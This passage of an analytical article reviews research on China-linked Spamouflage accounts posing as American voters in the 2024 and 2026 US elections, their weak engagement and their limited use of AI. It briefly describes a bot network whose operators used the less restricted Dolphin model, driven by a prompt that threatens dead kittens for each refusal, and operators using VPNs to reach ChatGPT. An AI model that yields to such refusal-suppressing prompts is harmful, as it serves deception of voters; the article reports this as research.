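YouTube told Bing and Paul that it had already terminated the channel Graphika flagged during "investigations into coordinated influence operations", and that the channel had very few views. Meta confirmed removing Spamouflage activity in two places on its platforms, neither of which had gained much of an audience. These statements matter for attribution as well as reach, because the public evidence tying the Harlan Report to Spamouflage is thin. YouTube evidently had its own reasons to treat the channel as part of an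 influence operation, though it did not say whose.

X did not respond to Reuters, but Axios' *Chinese-linked online network is stoking U.S. political divisions* (2024) reported the same day that the Harlan Report's X account was suspended, so the company may have acted without commenting. Klepper found several of the accounts still active on TikTok and X that morning. TikTok presumably banned the ones on its platform later, but X did not say what it did about the main set of accounts.

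The one clip that became popular was on TikTok, a Chinese-owned app that many American officials feared Beijing would use to sway the election. DFRLab's *Trends in China's US election interference illustrate its longer game* (2024) noted that Chinese activity on TikTok had been quite limited that year, and that there had been larger campaigns on both Facebook and X. No published evidence suggests that TikTok gave the clip special treatment, and its popularity can be explained without it.

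### The evidence for AI in the report

Graphika wrote that some of the content was "almost certainly AI-generated", but it did not say how much, show which posts it meant or explain how it could tell. The claim appears twice, once about the accounts in the report and once about Spamouflage accounts in general since mid-2023. The first claim covers material the accounts "seeded and amplified", so some of it could have been other people's AI images that the operators reposted.

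The only example of AI use that Graphika documents is the Harlan Report's old profile picture. Graphika calls the picture "likely" AI-generated, though in one sentence it refers to "an AI-generated avatar" without the qualifier. The Harlan videos were captioned news footage, and misquoting Biden required only typing a false caption, which any video app allows.

Some press coverage went further than Graphika's report. CyberScoop wrote that the accounts were "using AI-generated profile pictures", which suggests that they usually did so. Graphika reported that accounts in the main set used stock images as profile pictures, and that a different persona had a face that was probably AI-generated. Axios wrote that some of the "most recent" political content was almost certainly AI-generated, but Graphika did not limit its claim to the most recent content. Michigan Public stayed closer to the report,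 writing that the accounts sometimes used AI tools.

The accounts' odd English suggests that their operators did not use AI much for writing. By 2024 free chatbots could produce fluent English, and the awkward bios look more like the work of a person or an older translation program. The operators could have asked a chatbot for deliberate mistakes, but their blunt use of #American does not suggest that kind of subtlety.

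Other pro-China accounts did use AI faces. ODNI's *Election Security Update as of Mid-September 2024* (2024) mentioned accounts with AI-generated profile pictures, and AI news anchors, that tried to sow division over drugs, immigration and abortion. CyberScoop's statement would have been fair about some of those accounts. ODNI added that China was not using AI in any specific operation aimed at election outcomes, and that Russia had produced the most AI content about the election. It judged that generative AI was improving and speeding up parts of foreign influence operations but had not revolutionised them.

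Microsoft's *Lead-up to Election Day 2024* (2024) draws a similar conclusion about reach. A Russian group's staged video falsely accusing Harris of a hit-and-run had millions of impressions, while a video with an AI-generated imitation of Harris's voice had tens of thousands of views on X. Two videos are too few to prove a rule, but the Harlan Report's captioned news clips fit the same pattern.

### A network that did run on AI

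Linvill and Warren (2024), researchers at Clemson University, documented much heavier use of AI that autumn in *Digital Yard Signs*. They found at least 686 X accounts that used large language models, the software behind chatbots, to write replies to real users. The accounts had conservative personas and had posted over 130,000 times. They backed Trump, attacked four Democratic senators and took sides in two Republican primaries. They also chatted about sport, probably as camouflage.

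The posts themselves contained evidence of AI use. One account replied to Senator Sherrod Brown that it was an AI language model trained by OpenAI. In June the operators switched to Dolphin, a model with fewer restrictions, which often added notes explaining how it had followed its instructions. Some replies baffled readers by mentioning saving kittens. These mentions matched a prompt in which Dolphin's creator tells the model that a kitten will die each time it refuses a request. Graphika reports no slips like these from the Spamouflage accounts, whose slips were in Chinese.

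By mid-September the whole network had received 3,131 likes, about one for every 40 posts. A typical reply had several dozen views because it appeared under a post that people were already reading. At that rate, 130,000 replies would total several million views, more than the Biden clip had, but with very little sign of interest. Linvill and Warren thought the choice of candidates and issues did not suggest a foreign government, and that the network was possibly, "if not likely", a domestic campaign. The network is therefore not evidence about China, but it indicates how cheaply an operator could already produce fake American voters in bulk.

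Graphika expected Chinese operators to move toward using AI tools both to scale up their activities and to create deceptive content. It also expected them to develop better personas and co-opt influencers. This forecast has no deadline and applies to every Chinese operation, so it would have been hard to get wrong. Whether it had come true by 2026 is a separate question.

Incerti and colleagues estimated that pro-China influencers typically earned $400 to $800 a month from their videos, so some were spreading Beijing's message for their own profit. These influencers speak natural English and don't need an invented biography. DFRLab reported that China was already supporting studios to train Chinese and foreign influencers.

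### The presidential race and the congressional races

In July, the US intelligence view, given in ODNI's *Election Security Update* (2024), was that China "probably does not plan to influence the outcome" of the presidential race. Three days after Graphika published, ODNI's *Election Security Update as of Early September 2024* (2024) described small-scale Chinese efforts on social media that raised divisive issues and spread negative stories about both parties. This description fits Graphika's main set well. The Harlan Report's support for Trump doesn't necessarily contradict it, because an operator can pose as a Trump supporter to gain an audience. Microsoft made this point about Storm-1852, whose operators did not appear interested in helping any particular candidate.

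According to ODNI's *Election Security Update as of Early October 2024* (2024), China was trying to influence congressional races involving candidates of either party whom it saw as threats to its core interests, especially Taiwan. Microsoft identified four targets of Spamouflage, all Republicans who had denounced Beijing.

| Target | What the accounts posted | Response, where Microsoft reported it |
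| --- | --- | --- |
| Rep. Barry Moore, Alabama | Attacks on his support for Israel, often in antisemitic language | Some engagement from real users |
| Sen. Marco Rubio, Florida | Accusations of corruption from about two dozen accounts | Not reported |
| Sen. Marsha Blackburn, Tennessee | Criticism, then support for her opponent, Gloria Johnson | Virtually no authentic engagement |
| Rep. Michael McCaul, Texas | Accusations of insider trading and abuse of power | Not reported |

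The campaign against Blackburn went beyond the general disparagement Graphika had described, because its operators supported one candidate against another. They tagged politicians, celebrities and news outlets to attract attention, but again got little.

### Whether publicity helps a weak operation

If so few people noticed the accounts, a report about them could bring the operators more attention than their own posts did. CyberScoop noted that even prominent disinformation researchers worried about campaigns having more impact after exposure than before it. Microsoft similarly advised the press and officials not to exaggerate the threat from Russian hacker groups. Foreign governments can also benefit directly from overblown fears. ODNI uses "perception hacking" to mean attempts to cast doubt on an election or to claim interference that never happened, and both are easier when the public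 is alarmed.

Stubbs replied that the fear of foreign influence already existed and the risk was real. He said the public needed to know "what is and isn't happening" because some people had wildly exaggerated the effects of such operations and others had questioned whether the research was legitimate. He wanted the discussion to stick to what researchers could prove. Renée DiResta, who had worked on the 2022 midterm data, made a related argument in *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research is Good Again* (2026). She wrote that "evidence of *effort* is not evidence of *impact*", and that outside analysts are useful partly because they can show that a large and ominous network reached nobody.

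This is a good defence of publishing, provided that readers learn that the campaign failed as well as that it was attempted. Graphika did state the failure prominently, in the fourth of its key findings, but the first was that Spamouflage had become "more aggressive", and Stubbs repeated that to reporters. Most of the news stories mentioned the weak engagement further down. Graphika redacted the account names, so it at least didn't send curious readers to the posts. Nobody appears to have measured whether the coverage brought the surviving accounts a larger audience. It could hardly have helped the Harlan Report on TikTok, which had already banned the account.

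## The same method in the 2026 midterms

Graphika published a sequel, *The #Americans - Season 2*, on 30 October 2026, four days before the midterm elections. It describes three sets of activity on X. Some accounts posed as Americans, some posted divisive material about US politics, and the rest amplified it. Graphika concluded that the approach it documented in 2024 "remains in use".

### SpeedySMM, Josiah Taylor and Coolture

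The first set is a single account, @speedysmm4547, with 13,700 followers. Graphika judged it to be the successor to @speedysmm, which it had previously linked to Spamouflage and which is no longer on X. The evidence is unusually direct, because whoever runs the new account mentions the old one in the bio and tells people to follow the new one. Still, anyone could have written that, and Graphika calls the account only a "likely" part of Spamouflage.

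The account has unrelated posts from the early 2010s. Since June 2025 it has posted American political content, including attacks on Democratic leaders during the government shutdown that October and criticism of immigration policy. Graphika suspects that the operators bought or hijacked an old account, or kept one in reserve in case X acted against the original.

In the second set, four accounts promote "Josiah Taylor", a conservative persona with 14,700 followers. All four used to post standard Spamouflage content, and one focused on the war in Gaza before it began posting as a MAGA supporter. Those old posts are good evidence that the four accounts belong to Spamouflage, but weaker evidence that the Taylor account does, since Spamouflage operators also reposted real Trump supporters in 2024.

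The third set centres on Coolture, which presents itself as a Philippine culture account and has more than 200,000 followers. It was silent from 2022 to 2024 and now posts pro-China and divisive American content. It has both praised and attacked Trump, and has supported the American Communist Party. Spamouflage and other inauthentic pro-China accounts amplify it. Graphika thinks the operators took over a genuine account. ABC News' *Graphika finds China-linked Spamouflage accounts posing as US voters on X* (2026) reports that Graphika could not determine whether they hijacked the account or the original owner sold it or otherwise lost control of it.

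Graphika pointed out that an account this size gives Spamouflage an existing audience, which most of its personas lack. But its followers chose an account about Philippine culture, and presumably many of them can't vote in the United States. The Facebook Pages that Spamouflage had bought by 2023 also came with followers outside its target audience. Coolture's followers might be more useful for propaganda about the Philippines, which Spamouflage also targets.

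### Wide commas and closed circles

Graphika found full-width punctuation in posts or replies from all three sets. Chinese typing software produces these marks, which are as wide as a Chinese character. Computers store the wide comma (，) and the ordinary one (,) as different characters. If someone types English without changing the punctuation setting, the wide comma stays in the text and looks like an ordinary comma with too much space after it.

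Wide commas are limited evidence, because Japanese software also produces them and millions of people outside China type in Chinese. Like the 2024 slips, they reveal something about the operator's keyboard but not who the operator works for. They are easier to look for, since anyone with a collection of posts can search for them, whereas the 2024 slips were isolated mistakes that an analyst had to notice. Wide commas also suggest that a person typed at least part of the text, because chatbots normally use ordinary punctuation in English.

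Most of the engagement came from a few accounts inside each network. The exception was SpeedySMM, which regularly drew responses from both real and inauthentic users. That makes it the nearest equivalent to the Harlan Report, although nothing in Graphika's key findings compares with that persona's most popular video.

### Compared with 2024

| | 2024 | 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Platforms | X and TikTok, plus Harlan Report accounts on Instagram and YouTube | X |
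| Earlier identities | Clearest for Common fireman and the Harlan Report | Repurposed accounts in all three sets |
| Politics | Criticism of both parties, though the Harlan Report mostly backed Trump | Posts across the spectrum, sometimes from the same account |
| Doubts about US elections | Some posts | Frequent |
| Traces of Chinese | A post in Chinese and an automatic caption | Full-width punctuation in all three sets |
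| Engagement | Little from real users, except for the Harlan Report | Mostly from inside each network, except for SpeedySMM |
| AI | One profile picture, probably AI-generated, and other content that Graphika did not identify | One video criticising the democratic process |

The clearest change is the reliance on old accounts. *More Sophistication, Less Slop*, a study by the US security contractor Two Six Technologies, describes the same practice among inauthentic accounts more widely, with operators reusing old accounts for new campaigns instead of creating new ones. An old account has a plausible creation date and perhaps some followers, but its earlier posts may also reveal who runs it. Graphika used such posts to connect the four Josiah Taylor amplifiers to Spamouflage, as ISD had done to make its identifications in 2024.

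Operators can buy such accounts cheaply. In its *#PuppetMaster* investigation of April 2026, Graphika found 23 Facebook accounts linked to Spamouflage. Three still had a cover picture advertising Salva Store, a seller in Bangladesh. A connected website offered accounts from 2023 and 2024, which Graphika thought were probably hijacked, for $1.85 each, and new accounts for less.

These three sets used only X, but that probably isn't true of Spamouflage as a whole, since the *#PuppetMaster* accounts were spread over six platforms. Graphika blacked out the names in its 2024 screenshots, but this time it gave SpeedySMM's handle and linked to some of the posts, so readers can examine them while they remain online.

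### Little effect on voters, more on critics of Beijing

Darren Linvill, co-director of Clemson University's Media Forensics Hub, has tracked Spamouflage and saw "no chance it tips the balance in any real political conversation". ABC News reported that he called the network "famously bad at mimicking real Americans". Liu Chang, a spokesperson for the Chinese Embassy in Washington, said that China "has never and will never interfere" in US elections. The embassy issued a similar general denial in 2024.

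Linvill is confident even though he thinks foreign propaganda can work. In *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work*, an interview published by Jackson and Hendrix (2026), he and his colleague Patrick Warren described their study of Storm-1516, a Russian campaign that invents stories and pays influencers to spread them. They followed 11 false stories about extravagant purchases by Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, or his family. Most contained a word that hardly anyone had used alongside Zelenskyy's name before, such as "Cartier" or "yacht", so the researchers could count how many posts on X about him also included it. On average, a story made up about 8% of the conversation about Zelenskyy in the week after it appeared.

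Linvill thinks the Russians were trying to change what people talked about more than what they believed. No comparable figure seems to exist for Spamouflage, and producing one would be hard. The accounts posing as Americans mostly joined existing arguments, so their posts contain no equivalent of "Cartier" to count.

Linvill considers Spamouflage more effective at suppressing information, because its accounts "very frequently attack and harass" members of the Chinese diaspora. Other findings from 2026 support this view. Fulde-Hardy (2026), in *Save the Date for Spamouflage*, reported that the network had spread doctored flyers for events critical of China to disrupt them, a tactic Graphika had not seen before. DFRLab's *China-linked Spamouflage targets Tibetan parliament-in-exile elections* (2026) described how the network targeted the April vote for the exile parliament's 45 seats, and noted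 that Beijing had long tried to undermine the exile government.

Harassing someone takes far less reach than trying to sway an election. A hundred abusive replies that would go unnoticed in a national debate can fill one dissident's notifications, and a false flyer about an event only has to mislead the few dozen people planning to attend.

### What the operators asked ChatGPT to do

Graphika has to infer the use of AI from finished posts, while OpenAI can see operators' requests when they use its products. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) describes two groups of ChatGPT accounts that the company banned. The users in both groups probably worked from China. They wrote their prompts in Simplified Chinese and used VPNs to get around OpenAI's ban on access from the country.

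The first group, which OpenAI named "Data Center Bandwagon", asked ChatGPT for short comments and comic strips arguing that AI data centres were pushing up ordinary families' electricity bills. Its members posted the results on X, posing as Americans from various backgrounds and linking to genuine news stories. They also had ChatGPT write code to automate logins and manage interactions on several platforms, extract usernames from text, tidy data for worksheets and polish their work reports.

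One of those reports, about Facebook, recommended trustworthy personas with everyday lives, a mixture of advertising and ordinary posts, backup accounts, and enough separation between accounts to keep Facebook from noticing the coordination. OpenAI judged that a social media team at a private technology company with provincial government clients probably wrote the reports. If so, the team may have written them partly for the customer to read, and their descriptions of strategy may make the work sound more impressive than it was.

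The second group, "Tech and Tariffs", wanted comments and cartoons criticising US tariffs and technology policy. Users asked for the cartoons to show Trump but not Xi Jinping. They ordered short, colloquial comments in bulk, with character limits. One user described the accounts they ran as a "water army", a common Chinese term for coordinated accounts that flood a platform. Users also requested text in Italian, Japanese and the traditional characters used in Taiwan. Their vocabulary resembled that of China's public security system, but OpenAI couldn't establish who employed them.

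The Data Center Bandwagon group was trying to harass Li Ying, a Chinese dissident known as "Teacher Li", but ChatGPT refused to write personal attacks on him.

Most of the posts got little or no visible engagement. OpenAI put the activity in the lowest category of the Breakout Scale, which ranks influence operations by how far they spread. Operations in that category stay on one platform and show no sign of spreading beyond it. OpenAI has an interest in the subject, since it depends on data centres and some of the accounts spread false claims about OpenAI's security. It therefore had little reason to play down the threat, which makes its finding that the activity failed to spread easier to believe.

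Spamouflage itself had no more success with an AI video in April 2026. Graphika found 68 accounts and channels sharing "VENOM: The Blackmail Symbiote", which showed Trump possessed by an alien in the form of the sex trafficker Jeffrey Epstein and suggested that Trump had started the Iran war as a distraction. Watermarks showed that the operators had taken the video from an Instagram account specialising in AI videos, sometimes via a Chinese military blogger. The posts got almost no engagement except on Facebook, where the likes and comments came from 15 more inauthentic accounts.

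Graphika's *Deepfakes, Noise, and Doubt* describes how the network also used AI in a bilingual campaign against the Tibetan exile elections. Two Six Technologies found that, among pro-China accounts more generally, the share of original posts with images had doubled. Some of those images were AI-generated, and the company thought the operators were probably also using AI to translate.

AI therefore gave the operators more pictures, more languages and quicker paperwork, but no published evidence shows that it brought them more authentic engagement. In *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, DiResta (2026) similarly argues that AI can increase the number and quality of influence campaigns in general, but that their effect on public opinion is still in question.

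The evidence is probably skewed towards clumsy operators, who are easier to catch. OpenAI also sees only part of the activity. In February 2026 it reported on a user associated with Chinese law enforcement whose plans for "cyber special operations" emphasised Chinese open-weight models, which operators can download and run on their own computers. OpenAI has no record of what people ask those models to do.

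### How the 2024 forecasts turned out

In 2024 Graphika predicted more experiments with generative AI, better personas and the recruitment of real influencers. The AI prediction came true for Chinese operations as a group, but less clearly for the accounts posing as voters, since Graphika's key findings for 2026 mention only one AI-generated video.

There is little sign that the personas have improved. Graphika titled its list of the accounts' shared features "Same Old Story". An account that praises Trump, attacks Trump and supports communists is hardly more convincing than the anti-war activist who took three weeks off for depression. The operators seem to have acquired other people's accounts instead of improving the personas they had invented. The Facebook report polished with ChatGPT shows that at least one Chinese team knew what a good persona required, but not that it managed to build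 one.

Taking over Coolture gave the operators a real account's followers without having to win over its owner, so whether they recruited a genuine voice depends on the definition. The Data Center Bandwagon group came closest to what Graphika had described. Its members posed as Chinese immigrants in the United States and drafted messages to a YouTuber, encouraging a former Chinese police officer to talk about American policy failures. OpenAI thought the tactic was new but did not report whether it worked.

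### X's 200,000 accounts

On 27 August 2026 X announced that its safety team had identified about 200,000 suspected Chinese inauthentic accounts. About 200 of them had posted about AI and energy in a way that X said could "manipulate a legitimate debate". These 200 claimed that data centres were raising household electricity prices and straining the grid, and some shared AI-generated cartoons of data centre operators getting rich at the public's expense. The headline of Axios' *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage* (2026) went well beyond the announcement, which contained no evidence that the accounts had fuelled public anger about data centres.

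X did not name the accounts or attribute them to Spamouflage, and no one else appears to have publicly attributed them to it. The 200 accounts probably overlap with the group OpenAI described in June. TechSpot's *X says China used hundreds of bot accounts to amplify fears* (2026) pointed out that at least two of X's example images had appeared in OpenAI's report. Both companies' examples also used the hashtag #capacityauction, which refers to the auctions grid operators use to secure future power supplies. OpenAI mentioned Spamouflage only as a parallel, because that network had attacked Western rare-earth companies in 2022. It noted that a Tech and Tariffs account had posted the same images of the Philippine president as another Chinese operation, but did not consider this enough to prove a connection.

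Linvill checked part of X's claim by searching a Clemson database of suspended accounts for #capacityauction, a hashtag visible in X's screenshots, according to *X's Chinese data centre bots had almost no audience* (Stan, 2026). He found 90 posts, all from January, and at least 59 accounts with no engagement. The accounts had posted two or three times each before X suspended them. "No real humans saw these posts about data centers," he said. His search covered one hashtag and perhaps a third of the 200 accounts, so some of the others may have drawn more engagement. X's announcement had 3.2 million views by 1 September, about twice as many as the Harlan Report's most-viewed video.

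### Fewer people to check such claims

In response to X's announcement, DiResta warned against mistaking effort for impact, since a figure like 200,000 measures only how many accounts somebody created. She called the takedown X's first public one in years. Platforms used to give researchers data on the accounts they removed. The Stanford Internet Observatory, where she worked, published more than 70 analyses of takedowns and influence operations between 2019 and 2024. Outside researchers lack a platform's technical data, but they can follow an operation across several platforms and check whether anyone paid attention. Their evidence supported the platform's description of an operation in some cases but not others.

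Much of that system is gone. The State Department has dismantled its Global Engagement Center, which tracked foreign propaganda, and X has made data more expensive and harder for researchers to obtain. The Trump administration's under secretary for public diplomacy, Sarah Rogers, welcomed X's announcement as a shift towards exposing propaganda. DiResta replied that Twitter and Stanford used to do exactly this before critics recast the work as censorship. *How ideas of a vast censorship network moved from the online fringe* (Guo, Perez de Acha and Sona, 2026) traced that accusation's path into government policy. In *How MAGA Killed Foreign Influence Research* (2025), Techdirt had already accused Trump's supporters of wrecking the research and then demanding its results. DiResta is a party to this dispute, since she helped run one of the projects accused of censorship.

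Graphika and DFRLab still publish research, and Media Forensics Hub's *Hub Reports* include one on the return of Green Cicada, another China-linked network. Researchers have also found ways around the restrictions. Warren told Jackson and Hendrix that the Storm-1516 study relied mostly on commercial tools that count matching posts without providing their full text. This works when researchers know which words to count. Linvill could check the data centre posts because Clemson had kept data from suspended accounts and X's screenshots happened to show an obscure hashtag. X has not said what the other 199,800 or so accounts posted, so outsiders have no similar clue to work from.
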